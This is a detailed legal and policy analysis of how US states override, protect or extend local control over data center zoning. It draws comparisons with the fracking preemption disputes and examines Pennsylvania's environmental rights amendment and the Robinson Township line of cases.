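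The power grid is the closest thing data centers have to a shared gas pool. A state could argue that local bans push campuses into a few willing counties, where utilities must build expensive new lines even though there is spare capacity elsewhere. This argument is reasonable but weaker than the one about gas, because a utility can still sell the capacity left unused when a county turns down a campus, whereas poor drilling can make some of the gas in a pool permanently unrecoverable.

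If a county refuses a data center, the developer can install the same chips somewhere else. That mobility helps the county in court, but it is a problem for anyone who wants less frontier compute. The gas under Dryden, by contrast, stayed there when the town refused to allow drilling.

Most states also have no code or agency for data centers comparable to those for drilling. Colorado began to regulate oil and gas in 1915, and California's oil and gas supervisor has had its current statutory role since 1939. By the time of the fracking disputes, both states had agencies that licensed wells and supervised them from drilling to abandonment. Without similar state oversight of data centers, a developer will find it hard to argue that the state has taken over the whole subject.

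The lack of a state license for data centers also matters. Beck Energy had a state permit to drill a particular well in Munroe Falls, which made the conflict with the city's rules obvious. A data center developer usually has only narrower permits, such as those for generator emissions.

In *City of Riverside* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed cities to ban medical marijuana dispensaries although the state had legalized some medical marijuana activities. The state's marijuana laws only removed certain penalties and did not set up a comprehensive program to promote or protect dispensaries. In *Chevron*, Jenkins contrasted those laws with the oil law, which gave a state official the power to approve production methods. A sales tax exemption for data centers, or a duty to report water use, looks more like the marijuana laws.

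Property rights were also a bigger obstacle to local bans in the fracking disputes than they are for data centers. In many places one person owns the surface of the land and another owns the minerals below. The mineral owner cannot move the gas, and may have no other use for that property if a city bans the only practical way to extract it. This makes a takings claim more plausible, though still not easy to win. New York's court was unsympathetic, and distinguished an owner's right to a share of what a pool produces from a right to drill. A county that refuses a data center rarely leaves the owner with no other use for the land.

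The Colorado court worried that other cities would copy Longmont's fracking ban and create a statewide ban in practice, but it cited no evidence that this was happening. This argument would be stronger against data center bans, because a state could point to the hundreds of moratoria and bans that localities have already adopted.

The politics of data centers may also differ. On fracking, Texas's Republican legislature took power away from cities, while Democratic legislatures in Colorado and California gave some back. Opposition to data centers follows party lines less closely; Trenton, for example, whose voters overwhelmingly backed a limit, is in a strongly Republican county. Fewer landowners also have a direct financial stake in data centers than in gas drilling, which pays royalties to many people across a region. Legislators might therefore be less willing to override data center bans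 than Texas was to override Denton's fracking ban.

The gaps in state law that now protect local governments exist because data centers have only recently become controversial. Most legislatures could close them quickly, without writing a full regulatory code. Texas enacted HB 40, which preempted local fracking bans, less than seven months after Denton voted for one.

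## State laws that override, protect or extend local control

West Virginia is so far the only state that has overridden local data center zoning as plainly as Texas overrode local fracking bans. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania considered milder versions, but by the fall of 2026 leading politicians in both states wanted stricter rules for data centers. Florida and South Dakota have passed laws that protect local power, and several governors have added state obstacles to the local ones. In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

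| State and measure | Effect on local power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, HB 2014 | Removes it for certified large data centers | In force since July 2025 |
| New Hampshire, SB 439 | Would have made data centers a by-right use in some districts | Tabled in May 2026 |
| Pennsylvania, SB 939 | Would have required equal treatment with other industry, and quick decisions | Weakened in February 2026, never passed |
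| Pennsylvania, SB 991 and HB 502 | Would move some approvals to state bodies | Proposed in the 2025–26 session |
| Montana, SB 212 | Creates a "right to compute" that might limit zoning | Enacted in 2025 |
| Florida, SB 484 | Protects it | Enacted in May 2026 |
| South Dakota, SB 135 | Protects it | Enacted in March 2026 |
| Pennsylvania, Executive Order 2026-05 | Makes state permits depend on local approval | Signed in August 2026 |
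| New York, Executive Order 62 | Adds a state pause of up to a year | Signed in July 2026 |
| Maine, LD 307 | Would have added a state pause | Vetoed in April 2026 |
| Texas, order on grid connections | Adds a state pause | Issued in August 2026 |

### West Virginia's override

West Virginia Governor Patrick Morrisey signed House Bill 2014 in April 2025 to attract large data centers and the power plants that serve them. The Intelligencer (2025) reports that it took effect on July 11. The override of local control is in the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*, a section of the state code that bars counties and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that "limit, in any way, the creation of" a certified data center, or its construction, expansion or operation. The section also exempts these projects from local requirements, including zoning,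 noise and lighting rules, building permits, inspections and licenses.

The legislature declared it meant "to occupy the whole field" and explicitly set aside cities' home rule powers. Because the wording explicitly includes zoning, it avoids the gap that allowed the drilling bans in Dryden and Middlefield to stand. The Regulatory Review notes that the legislature justified the override partly by competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

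The override applies to data centers with a "critical IT load" (in effect, IT power) of at least 90 MW, according to guidance from the West Virginia Division of Economic Development (2025). That is about 7 percent of the IT power of Colossus 2, so any frontier campus would easily qualify. Counties can still zone smaller data centers, so the law is almost the reverse of Trenton's 25 MW limit.

Counties and cities can still collect taxes and service fees from a certified project on the same terms as from other businesses, but they cannot refuse it. Broadband Breakfast's *New West Va. Law Grants Sweeping Exemptions to Attract Data Centers* reports that Delegate Evan Hansen, a Democrat, tried and failed to amend the bill to keep local zoning. A later West Virginia bill would have restored local authority, but the override is still in the code.

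Putnam County shows how little a county can do under this law. After Google announced plans for a data center in the town of Buffalo, the county commission signed a resolution in September 2026 stating that it expects developers to pay the full cost of their utilities, protect the water supply and limit light and noise. Jordan Charbonneau, whose farm in the county lies on a proposed pipeline route for another data center, welcomed the resolution but said the state law left "not a lot of faith that these are going to mean anything" (Johnson, 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*).

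Morrisey's administration responded to the opposition in August with a plan that promises communities a voice. But the plan's key principles lack the force of law (Johnson, 2026, *Morrisey's data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*).

### Equal treatment and deadlines

A state can also leave zoning in place but forbid localities from treating data centers worse than other industries. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 939* (2025), which two Republican senators introduced in July 2025, took this approach in a section on "uniformity of local ordinances." It covered data centers with at least 50 MW of IT power. Walko and Skovdal give the example of a township that allows 60-foot warehouses and requires 50 feet of screening next to homes. Under the bill, the township could not limit a large data center to 50 feet in height or require 100 feet of screening,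 even if the data center would be noisier.

The bill would also have given municipalities 30 days to process a use permit and 120 days to decide on a conditional use. If a municipality missed the deadline, the application would be approved automatically ("deemed approval"). A township could still refuse within the deadline, but 120 days is short for a board of part-time officials that needs independent studies of noise, water and traffic for a gigawatt campus. A court can more easily overturn a refusal that rests on thin evidence.

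In Pennsylvania Senate Republicans' *Landmark Legislation Introduced to Make Pennsylvania a Leader in AI*, the sponsors said they wanted to make the state the leading destination for data centers and AI. Seven months later, a Senate committee removed the fast track and the limits on local ordinances. PA Environment Daily's *Capitolwire.com* (2026) reports that the new text required data centers to secure their own power and directed state officials to respect a local denial. The committee did not send even this version to the full Senate.

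New Hampshire's Senate Bill 439 began as a set of statewide minimum standards that towns could have added to. Senator Debra Altschiller, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026 with requirements including setbacks, noise limits and written proof that the grid could serve the site. The Senate removed many of these requirements, and in May the Republican majority on a House committee won an 11–9 vote to turn the bill into a ban on local rules specific to data centers. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Bill would forbid NH towns from enacting regulations specific to data centers* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Diane Pauer, who argued that a data center is an enterprise like any other.

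Pauer and Keith Ammon wrote the new text in the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2026-1807h to SB439* (2026), which made data centers "a permitted use by right" in commercial and industrial districts. It also barred towns from regulating them more strictly than other uses in the same district, except through "ordinances of general applicability." The New Hampshire Planners Association (2026), which represents almost 200 planners, had opposed an earlier version that required towns to allow data centers in those districts.

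Nine days after the committee vote, the full House voted 304 to 11 to set the override bill aside, on a motion from Ammon himself, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to municipal data center zoning* (2026). In September, Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, opposed a possible data center in the town of Bow and planned to put a multi-year statewide moratorium in the next budget, according to Dario (2026), in *Governor Ayotte proposes data center moratorium*. Two weeks later, the Republican Senate president also backed a moratorium, according to Matherly (2026), in *In policy shift, Republicans say they'll pursue a moratorium*.

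The two bills would mostly have undone bans, power caps and special standards in places that already had suitable industrial land. Neither would have forced a county to rezone farmland, so the developer of the 1,000 MW campus described earlier would still have needed the county to approve a rezoning. A town could have responded to the bills by shrinking its industrial districts, though that would also have hurt other businesses.

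New Hampshire's exception for general ordinances might have left another way around the law. A town could have capped electrical demand at 25 MW for every building, whatever its use. Hardly any businesses except data centers would reach that limit, so a developer would argue that the cap was effectively a data center ban, and a court would have to decide whether the ordinance's wording or its effect mattered more.

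### State bodies that decide instead

Some states let local officials decide on a data center but not on its power plant. In Ohio, the state's Power Siting Board approves large power plants, including those that serve a single data center. *The Power Plant Next Door* (Goodnight, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Innovation Ohio, describes a case in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus. Amazon's cloud business used an accelerated state process to win approval for 228 gas-powered fuel cells next to an elementary school, without a city vote. Goodnight contrasts this with solar farms, which rural counties in Ohio can block.

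An Ohio city can therefore still refuse a data center, but if it approves one, it may also get an on-site power plant. A cautious city might ask for a promise about on-site power in a development agreement before rezoning the land.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 502 would also override some local zoning. A new state board could approve on-site power plants of 25 MW or more despite local zoning, but the data center itself would still be subject to it. Walko and Skovdal explain that the board could not approve a plant on land that has been zoned residential since January 1, 2024. They read this to mean that a municipality could not block a plant by rezoning land as residential after that date.

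Senate Bill 991 would have the state's environmental department choose at least 15 sites for data centers, such as closed power stations. A developer would still need zoning clearance, presumably from the municipality. The department would then take over inspections and approval of the development plan, so local officials could no longer delay a project at those stages. If 15 sites each held a campus with 1 GW of IT power, their combined 15 GW would nearly match the total for all the data centers in Epoch AI's database.

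All three Pennsylvania bills belonged to the two-year session that has just ended. On October 22, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) listed data centers among the issues lawmakers would leave unresolved. Unpassed bills lapse when a session ends, so supporters have to reintroduce them in 2027.

### The right to compute

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act, SB 212, limits government power over computing in general. It treats owning and using computational resources as part of the fundamental rights to property and free expression. A government action that restricts this ownership or use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Governments often fail this kind of test, known as strict scrutiny, whereas courts uphold ordinary zoning if its justification is fairly debatable.

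The act does not mention zoning, but it defines computational resources broadly enough to include hardware and infrastructure, so a developer could argue that a county's ban on data centers restricts the use of those resources. The county could reply that it has only regulated a building, and that anyone may own and use computers elsewhere. The act also counts preventing nuisances from physical data center infrastructure as a compelling interest, which would help a county defend noise limits.

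If the act applied, a county would find a ban or a power cap harder to defend because it would have to show that milder rules would not work. But a court that followed New York's reasoning in the drilling cases would require clearer language before letting a general right to compute displace zoning. The act is best seen as a serious litigation risk for Montana's counties, though it falls well short of West Virginia's override.

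The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a version of the act elsewhere, and New Hampshire legislators have considered a constitutional right to compute. A constitutional right would threaten local control more than a statute would, because neither towns with home rule powers nor a later legislature could easily override it.

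### Laws that protect local power

Florida and South Dakota have passed laws to prevent preemption. The North Dakota Legislature's memo *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) describes both. Florida's SB 484 preserves local authority over zoning and permits, and lets communities set stricter standards for large data centers or deny them. It also creates a permitting process that treats a major modification as a new application, which could matter for a campus that grows in stages.

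South Dakota's SB 135 forbids the state from preempting or limiting local ordinances "limiting, prohibiting, or otherwise regulating" data centers, so it protects full bans as well as milder rules.

These laws mainly protect local governments in court. A developer in South Dakota can hardly argue that state regulation of electricity implicitly displaces a county's ban, because the legislature has ruled that out. The laws do not protect against claims based on vested rights or the federal Constitution. A legislature also cannot normally bind the next one by statute, so if South Dakota's legislators want a gigawatt campus in 2028, they can repeal SB 135 and override the counties in the same bill.

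A Republican state senator has proposed letting Pennsylvania municipalities adopt moratoria on data centers, according to Spotlight PA (2026). They currently lack this power under *Naylor*. As of May, the Senate had not voted on the proposal.

### State permits that wait for local approval

Governor Josh Shapiro has given Pennsylvania's municipalities more leverage without changing zoning law. The state House passed Shapiro's data center plan as House Bill 2650 in June 2026, but the Senate did not act on it, as Urbano recounts. On August 18 Shapiro put much of the plan into force through Executive Order 2026-05. McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* explains how the order treats data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW:

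- If a developer accepts the state's standards on energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment, state agencies review the project while local officials do. But "no state permit will issue until all local approvals have been secured."
- If the developer does not accept them, the state's environmental department does not begin its review until every local approval is in place.

McGuireWoods concludes that the order effectively gives communities a veto and may work as a moratorium in many places. That is true as long as the local refusal is lawful. The order does not repeal Pennsylvania's rule against exclusionary zoning, so a township that bans data centers entirely can still lose in court, and a court-ordered approval would presumably satisfy the order.

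The delay may be the bigger change for a developer that rejects the standards. If the local and state reviews each take a year, a developer that could once go through both at once would now need two years. This gives companies a strong reason to accept the standards. A future governor could withdraw the order without the legislature's approval.

Shapiro's position shifted within the year. Walko and Skovdal noted in February that the governor's original standards were meant partly to provide speed and certainty in permitting. The August order removed all data center projects from the state's fast-track permit program, including those already admitted.

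### Statewide pauses

Unlike Pennsylvania's order, New York's pause cannot be lifted by a town willing to host a data center. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on July 14, 2026, stops state permits for up to a year for data centers with a peak demand above 50 MW. In June the legislature had passed a broader pause covering data centers from 20 MW, which the North Dakota memo listed in July as awaiting Hochul's signature.

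Maine nearly became the first state to pause large data center projects. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have halted projects over 20 MW while officials studied their effects, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, because it had no exception for a $550 million redevelopment of an industrial site in the town of Jay. The legislature failed to override the veto. Mills then signed a bill that bars data centers from state business tax incentives, and she set up a council to work out a long-term policy. Because Mills vetoed LD 307 over the missing exception, a new bill that includes it could well succeed under a governor who shares her view.

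On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections for data centers. The pause also applies whether or not a county wants a project, but a campus that generates all its own power may not need a connection.

For anyone who wants less frontier compute, these pauses matter more than most local refusals. A developer that one New York town rejects can try another, but a statewide pause applies to every town, including those that would have welcomed a campus.

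### Who should decide

The case for state control is that a data center's neighbors bear much of the burden, while people across the state can share in the benefits. A county board answers only to the county's voters, so it may refuse a project that would leave the state as a whole better off. *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan* (Aton, 2026) reports that the state's law would put half of the tax revenue from data centers toward reducing the state income tax, which would benefit taxpayers who live too far away to hear the cooling units. *Some West Virginia Lawmakers Support Data Centers Amid Pushback* (GovTech, 2026) reports that some lawmakers also say developers are interested in the region now and the risks are lower than residents fear.

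Supporters also object to local rules that vary by municipality. Pennsylvania has more than 2,500 municipalities, and each can set its own limits on height and noise. Joe Pittman, the Republican leader of the state Senate, told Spotlight PA that Pennsylvania must compete with its neighbors for responsible development. A single state process would let developers predict the cost and timing of approval.

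State standards can also protect residents. Paul Friel, a Democratic state representative in Pennsylvania, pointed out that many of the state's rural municipalities have no zoning ordinance, according to The Allegheny Front. Friel was arguing for local control, but the same fact supports a statewide minimum standard. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, wants uniform rules that would require developers to help pay for new energy and to use cooling systems that recirculate water.

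One argument for local control is fairness, since the people who live beside a campus put up with the noise, traffic and pipelines. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, warns that Pennsylvania's preemption bills would weaken community participation and public oversight along with municipal power. The right to refuse also makes developers negotiate. Saline Township could bargain for money and design conditions after it voted no, whereas Putnam County can only state its expectations. The benefits to the rest of the state may also be smaller than promised. The Regulatory Review cites a Brookings report that found fewer local jobs than many supporters of data centers claim.

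The complaint about patchwork rules is weaker for data centers than for power lines. A power line must cross every county on its route, so one refusal can stop it, but a data center needs only one willing county with enough power. The position of Jeff Keicher, a Republican state representative in Illinois, fits this difference. Reed (2026), in *Pressure mounts for lawmakers to regulate new data centers*, quotes him as saying that refusal should be each community's "purview" but should not hold back other communities.

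The best arrangement for residents is probably close to Florida's, where state standards apply everywhere and local governments can go further. It works for developers only as long as enough local governments approve data centers. If refusals became so common that a state had no suitable sites left, the argument for overriding them would be much stronger, so local control is easiest to justify when it does little to limit frontier compute.

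### Unpopular or merely early

In July 2026, the American Planning Association counted one state that limits data center zoning and 27 that limit zoning for large renewable energy facilities. The two figures are hard to compare, so the gap may not mean that many more data center overrides are coming. Some of the 27 states have had laws on power plants for decades, and these came to cover wind and solar farms only as the farms grew larger. Just six states have recently set specific limits on how strict or lenient local wind or solar rules can be. The Regulatory Review refers to "several" states that limit local regulation of data centers, but it may be using a broader definition.

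The count is low partly because local opposition became a national issue only in 2025 and 2026, and most legislatures have had one or two sessions to react. West Virginia passed its override in the spring of 2025, before most local moratoria existed. In the fracking disputes, Texas acted only after a city had banned fracking, an activity the state valued.

Politics seems to explain more. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group. Only about 11 percent of the bills in Congress and the 2026 state legislatures created or increased incentives, down from about 32 percent in the previous set. States had enacted 47 measures by the end of July, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut back incentives. The only two that increased incentives were from April 2025. The North Dakota memo likewise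 found that most proposals on siting would preserve or expand local authority.

Legislators also backed away from overrides they could have pursued. In New Hampshire, Republicans had a majority on the committee, and Pennsylvania's Senate committee weakened a bill by members of its own party. McGuireWoods cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities. The poll doesn't show how many would oppose one in another county, but few legislators can be sure that the next campus will be built outside their district.

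The plans for 2027 mostly point the same way:

- **Pennsylvania.** Democrats who won Republican seats in November intend to make data center regulation a priority, according to Rizzo (2026), in *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?*
- **Colorado.** Two competing bills died in 2026. Legislators are now drafting proposals that include a moratorium on the largest facilities, though also possible tax incentives, as The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports.
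- **Tennessee.** Local leaders complain that state law already ties their hands, according to The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Lawmakers to Weigh Data Center Rules as Local Governments Push Back* (2026). Justin Jones, a state representative, has filed a bill to keep data centers off farmland, as The Nashville Focal's *Tennessee Rep. Justin Jones Files Bill to Ban Data Centers on Farmland* (2026) reports.
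- **Ohio.** Voters may decide on an initiative to ban data centers of 25 MW or more throughout the state.
- **Kentucky and Iowa.** These are harder to predict. A Kentucky legislator is drafting what James (2026), in *Kentucky lawmakers expect to take another shot at a data center bill*, expects to be the leading bill of the session. Iowa's lawmakers must settle the state's role in regulating data centers, according to News From The States' *Data center policy a 'ubiquitous' and 'pressing' issue for state lawmakers* (2026).

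None of these states seems to have a prefiled bill that would override local data center zoning, so a direct override like West Virginia's looks unlikely in most of them next year. Narrower changes, such as state approval of on-site power plants or deadlines for local decisions, are more plausible because they attract less attention and legislators can present them as energy or permitting reform. In Pennsylvania, a law that went further might also conflict with the state constitution's environmental rights amendment.

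## Pennsylvania's environmental rights amendment as a limit on preemption

In 2012 Pennsylvania's legislature overrode local zoning by requiring towns to allow gas drilling in every zoning district. The state supreme court struck down that requirement the next year. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on Article I, Section 27 of the state constitution, an environmental rights amendment. Such amendments, which supporters also call green amendments, give people a constitutional right to a clean or healthy environment. If the legislature copied West Virginia's data center law, towns would probably use the same argument to challenge the new law.

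### The three clauses of Section 27

Pennsylvania voters approved Section 27 in May 1971, after both houses of the legislature had backed it unanimously. The fullest account of its three short clauses is the lead opinion in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2013).

The amendment's first clause gives people a right to clean air and pure water, and to the preservation of the environment's "natural, scenic, historic and esthetic values." A law that unreasonably impairs this right is unconstitutional. Officials must also consider the environmental effects of a decision before they make it. But the clause does not rule out economic development or require the landscape to stay as it is.

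The second clause makes public natural resources "the common property of all the people, including generations yet to come." An early draft listed the resources, among them air, water, fish and wildlife, but legislators removed the list because some worried it would narrow the clause. Under the lead opinion, these resources include state-owned land, waterways, the air, groundwater, and wild plants and animals. The groundwater under a private farm field is generally a public natural resource, even though the field itself is not.

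The third clause makes the Commonwealth (the state) the trustee of these resources and requires it to "conserve and maintain" them for everyone. A trustee manages property for others' benefit and must act with care, put the beneficiaries' interests before its own, and treat them all fairly. The beneficiaries here include people not yet born. The state must therefore restrain both private companies and its own agencies from degrading public resources.

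The clause names "the Commonwealth", not the legislature, as trustee, and the lead opinion concludes that local governments share the duty. If a township is also a trustee, the legislature may not be free to use preemption to take away the powers the township needs to carry out that duty.

For about four decades the amendment had little effect. Dernbach (2022), in *Thinking Anew About the Environmental Rights Amendment*, mainly blames *Payne v. Kassab* (1973), in which residents of Wilkes-Barre tried to stop the state from taking half an acre of a riverside park to widen a street. The Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, asked whether the project complied with environmental statutes, whether officials had made a reasonable effort to limit the damage, and whether the harm clearly outweighed the benefits. The residents lost, and so did most people who relied on Section 27 afterward. A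 project that complied with existing law was unlikely to fail this test, so the legislature in effect decided how much the amendment required.

### What Act 13 required

Governor Tom Corbett signed Act 13 in February 2012, during a boom in drilling in the Marcellus Shale. The House had passed the final version by 101 votes to 90. Section 3303 of the act declared that state environmental laws occupied the whole field of oil and gas regulation. Section 3304 then told every municipality what its zoning had to allow:

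| Use | By right | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas wells | In every district | A town could refuse a well in a residential district if it could not be at least 500 feet from existing buildings |
| Ponds for drilling water and waste | In every district | At least 300 feet from existing buildings |
| Compressor stations | In agricultural and industrial districts | A conditional use elsewhere, with distance and noise limits |
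| Gas processing plants | In industrial districts | A conditional use in agricultural districts, with distance and noise limits |

Towns could not limit drilling hours or require larger setbacks than the state did, and their rules on noise, lighting and height could be no stricter than those for other development. Towns had 30 days to decide on by-right uses and 120 days for conditional uses, the same deadlines that Senate Bill 939 later proposed for data centers. A town with an unlawful ordinance could lose its share of the state's fees on gas wells. If it had acted willfully or recklessly, it might also have to pay the other side's legal costs.

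Act 13 also set minimum distances between wells and streams or wetlands, but the state's environmental department had to waive them for any driller that submitted a plan with other protective measures. Municipalities could comment on a drilling permit but could not appeal it.

Seven municipalities sued in March 2012, joined by two local officials, an environmental group, its director, and a doctor who objected to the act's limits on sharing information about drilling chemicals. In April, five days before the override was due to take effect, a judge temporarily blocked it from displacing existing local ordinances.

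Not all of these municipalities had opposed drilling. Mount Pleasant Township, which has about 3,500 people, had once allowed gas wells by right everywhere and ended up with 108 of them. Its manager described an explosion, a spill and seven fires at well sites. The township then made drilling a conditional use so that it could review each site, and Act 13 would have forced it to reverse that change.

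### Four votes and two reasons

The municipalities won 4–2 in December 2013. Chief Justice Ronald Castille wrote the lead opinion, which Justices Debra Todd and Seamus McCaffery joined. They found that three parts of the act violated Section 27.

Castille objected that Section 3303 required municipalities to ignore their duties as trustees. He accepted that municipalities get their zoning power from the legislature, which can normally take it back. But their environmental duties come from the constitution, so the legislature cannot excuse them from those duties or remove the authority they reasonably need to carry them out.

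Castille gave two reasons for striking down Section 3304. First, a rule that allows industry by right in every kind of district cannot conserve public resources, because land and water differ from place to place and the effects "cannot reasonably be assessed on the basis of a statewide average." Second, the rule placed much heavier burdens on some communities than on others, which violated a trustee's duty to treat beneficiaries fairly.

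The court rejected the waivers for wells near water because the act did not say how much protection was enough. If a driller challenged a permit condition, the department had to prove the condition was necessary, while neighbors could not appeal. Justice Todd's follow-up opinion in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2016) lists the provisions the court struck down in full and others it barred the state from enforcing.

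Justice Max Baer supplied the fourth vote but did not rely on Section 27. He thought the act violated substantive due process, which protects people from arbitrary or unreasonable laws. The lower court had also struck down Section 3304 on that ground. The challengers had argued that zoning is meant to keep incompatible uses apart and that people rely on it when they buy homes. They concluded that a legislature that sets zoning rules itself may not allow heavy industry throughout residential neighborhoods.

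Only three of the six participating justices signed the Section 27 analysis, so it was a plurality opinion. Later courts were bound by the result but not the reasoning. A lawyer defending a data center override could therefore argue that *Robinson Township* decided little beyond the validity of Act 13.

### A majority adopts the trust

In 2016 the state's utility commission asked the supreme court to disavow the plurality's analysis of Section 27, according to *Robinson Township Revisited* (2016), a summary by the law firm Babst Calland. In June 2017, a majority of the court adopted much of that analysis in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth*.

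The case concerned the state's proceeds from leasing public forests for gas drilling. The legislature had moved some of that money from the conservation department to the general budget. An environmental foundation sued and won 4–2, according to The Regulatory Review's *State Court Breathes Fresh Air into Pennsylvanians' Environmental Rights* (2017). The court reasoned that the gas belonged to the trust, so the royalties from selling it did too, and the state could spend them only on the trust's purposes.

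The decision also overruled the *Payne* test, so the state can no longer defend a law under Section 27 merely by showing that everyone followed the relevant statutes. The majority said the trustee's duties apply to all agencies and entities of government, "both statewide and local."

A majority of the court therefore considers a township a trustee. But the 2017 case did not involve zoning, and the majority did not decide whether the legislature may take zoning power away from a local trustee. That part of the argument still rests on the three votes from 2013.

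### Later limits

In *Gorsline v. Board of Supervisors of Fairfield Township* (2018), neighbors opposed a gas well in a district for homes and farms. The state supreme court ruled for them, but only because the company had not shown that the well met the township's zoning ordinance. The court did not decide the Section 27 claim. It also said that the township could amend its ordinance to allow drilling there and drilling was not fundamentally incompatible with homes or farms.

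The Commonwealth Court went further that year in *Frederick v. Allegheny Township Zoning Hearing Board*. The township allowed gas wells in every district if they met certain standards, and residents challenged a permit for one well. As Wallace (2026) explains in *Township of Marple v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*, *Frederick* requires challengers to show with evidence that the government's action affects the values in the first clause and unreasonably impairs them. The residents failed this test because the zoning board had believed testimony that drilling and farming had long coexisted in the township and that gas development would help preserve farms. The court added that the residents should have taken complaints about how the company drilled to the state agencies that issued its operating permits.

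*Marple* itself is a better guide to what would happen to a data center override, because it involves a state power to set aside local zoning. Under Pennsylvania's planning code, the utility commission can exempt a utility's building from zoning if its location is reasonably necessary for the public's convenience or welfare. PECO, the gas and electric utility for the Philadelphia area, wanted this exemption for a gas facility in Marple Township.

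The commission granted the exemption in 2022 without weighing noise, air pollution or the risk of an explosion. In 2023 the Commonwealth Court sent the case back and required "a constitutionally sound environmental impact review." An administrative judge then heard experts from both sides and mostly believed PECO's. The township's air quality expert, for example, had assumed that an emergency generator would run all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas PECO planned to test it for an hour a week and otherwise use it only in emergencies. The commission approved the exemption again, and the Commonwealth Court upheld the approval in February 2026.

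The township had wanted the commission to study alternative sites, as some states' environmental review laws require. Residents also wanted it to consider the climate effects of burning the gas that would pass through the facility. Judge Stacy Wallace rejected both demands. She wrote that Pennsylvania has no statute requiring such a review, and that whether the state should use natural gas is a question for the legislature. The environmental lawyer David Mandelbaum, in *Township of Marple and the Scope of Agency Environmental Review*, calls this the court's "narrow view" of the amendment.

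If courts apply this approach to data centers, a state agency that overrides a township will have to study the noise and pollution from the specific building at its specific site. The agency may not have to consider emissions from the distant power plants that supply the building. For a campus that draws 1,000 MW from the grid, the study could omit most of the air pollution.

The state supreme court seems more sympathetic to Section 27 than the Commonwealth Court. In July 2024 it let environmental groups join a lawsuit over a greenhouse gas regulation because the state's own lawyers had failed to argue that Section 27 supported the rule, according to *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds State's Legal Representation Legally Inadequate* (McKinstry and Dernbach, 2024). That decision concerned who could take part in the case, so it is only modest evidence of how the justices would rule on zoning.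 Dernbach is also not neutral. An editor's note to his *Public Natural Resources, Common Property, and the Public Trust Doctrine* (2026) discloses his advocacy and litigation on the amendment and adds that the court cited his work in 2013 and 2017.

The supreme court does not appear to have issued a new ruling on the amendment's meaning in January 2026. Posts dated January 6 on the website of Green Amendments For The Generations (2026), an advocacy group, describe two victories in the court, but those are the earlier decisions on Act 13 and on drilling revenue from state forests.

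### A Pennsylvania copy of West Virginia's law

Suppose Pennsylvania exempted certified data centers of at least 90 MW, along with their on-site power plants, from all local zoning, noise and lighting rules. Suppose also that the state certified projects by size, without reviewing each site. A township sues after a developer announces a gas-powered campus on land zoned for homes and farms. To win under the plurality's reasoning, the township must establish four things.

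**The law forces industry into unsuitable districts.** Act 13 listed the districts where towns had to allow each use. A data center law copied from Act 13 would have much the same effect, because no district would be off limits.

The state's best reply is that the legislature can take back a power it granted. Even the challengers in *Robinson Township* conceded that the legislature could remove municipalities' zoning power entirely. Act 13 required towns to rewrite their own ordinances and approve drilling, whereas the copied law would only bar them from interfering. The state could also cite *Gorsline* and argue that if a gas well can be compatible with homes and farms, so can a data center.

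The first part of this reply is strong but does not settle the case. Castille wrote that if the legislature had taken over completely, it would have shifted the constitutional duties onto itself. The state would then have to show that its own law conserved air and water. *Gorsline* helps the state less, because the court let the township decide whether drilling belonged in a district. The township in this example probably wins on this point.

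**The law harms public natural resources.** A campus that burns gas around the clock pollutes the air, and one that uses evaporative cooling may strain local groundwater. Noise and bright lights are harder to bring under the trust because they do not use up a natural resource, though they could affect the scenic and esthetic values in the amendment's first clause.

The state's reply here is that the township must prove actual harm, since data centers vary widely, some use little water, and state air and water permits would still apply. The courts decided *Robinson Township* on written statements, without a trial. Justice Thomas Saylor argued in dissent in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Robinson Twp, et al v. PUC* (2016) that the challengers should have had to support their claims of harm with evidence.

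This is probably the township's weakest point. *Marple* shows how easily a local government can lose once a judge compares its experts with a large company's. The township would do better to challenge the law over a particular gas-powered campus than to argue that data centers are harmful in general. It would need measurements of the local water supply and emissions models that use realistic operating hours.

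Under the plurality's reasoning, the legislature could not fix the law just by adding uniform statewide limits, such as a 500-foot setback and a maximum noise level, because a setback that protects a warehouse district may do little for a valley where every house has its own well.

The state could answer with Justice Eakin's dissent in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. He pointed out that Section 27 makes resources the property of all the people, not just those who live in one township. In his view, only the legislature can balance local damage against the state's need for energy and jobs, and it cannot do so by "giving 2,500 vetoes to local governments." Eakin was thinking partly of pipelines. Like power lines, they need uniform rules more than data centers do.

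Reviewing each site would serve the state better than setting uniform standards. In *Marple*, the court allowed the commission to override local zoning after the commission held hearings, let the township call witnesses and considered the effects of the specific building. A state board could do the same for data centers. The review would take time and produce a record that opponents could challenge, but the township would probably lose if the board reviewed the site carefully.

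**A majority of the current court accepts the reasoning.** All four justices in the 2017 majority remain on the seven-member court. Pennsylvania's voters retained three of them in November 2025, and the fourth, Todd, who had also joined the 2013 plurality, is now chief justice.

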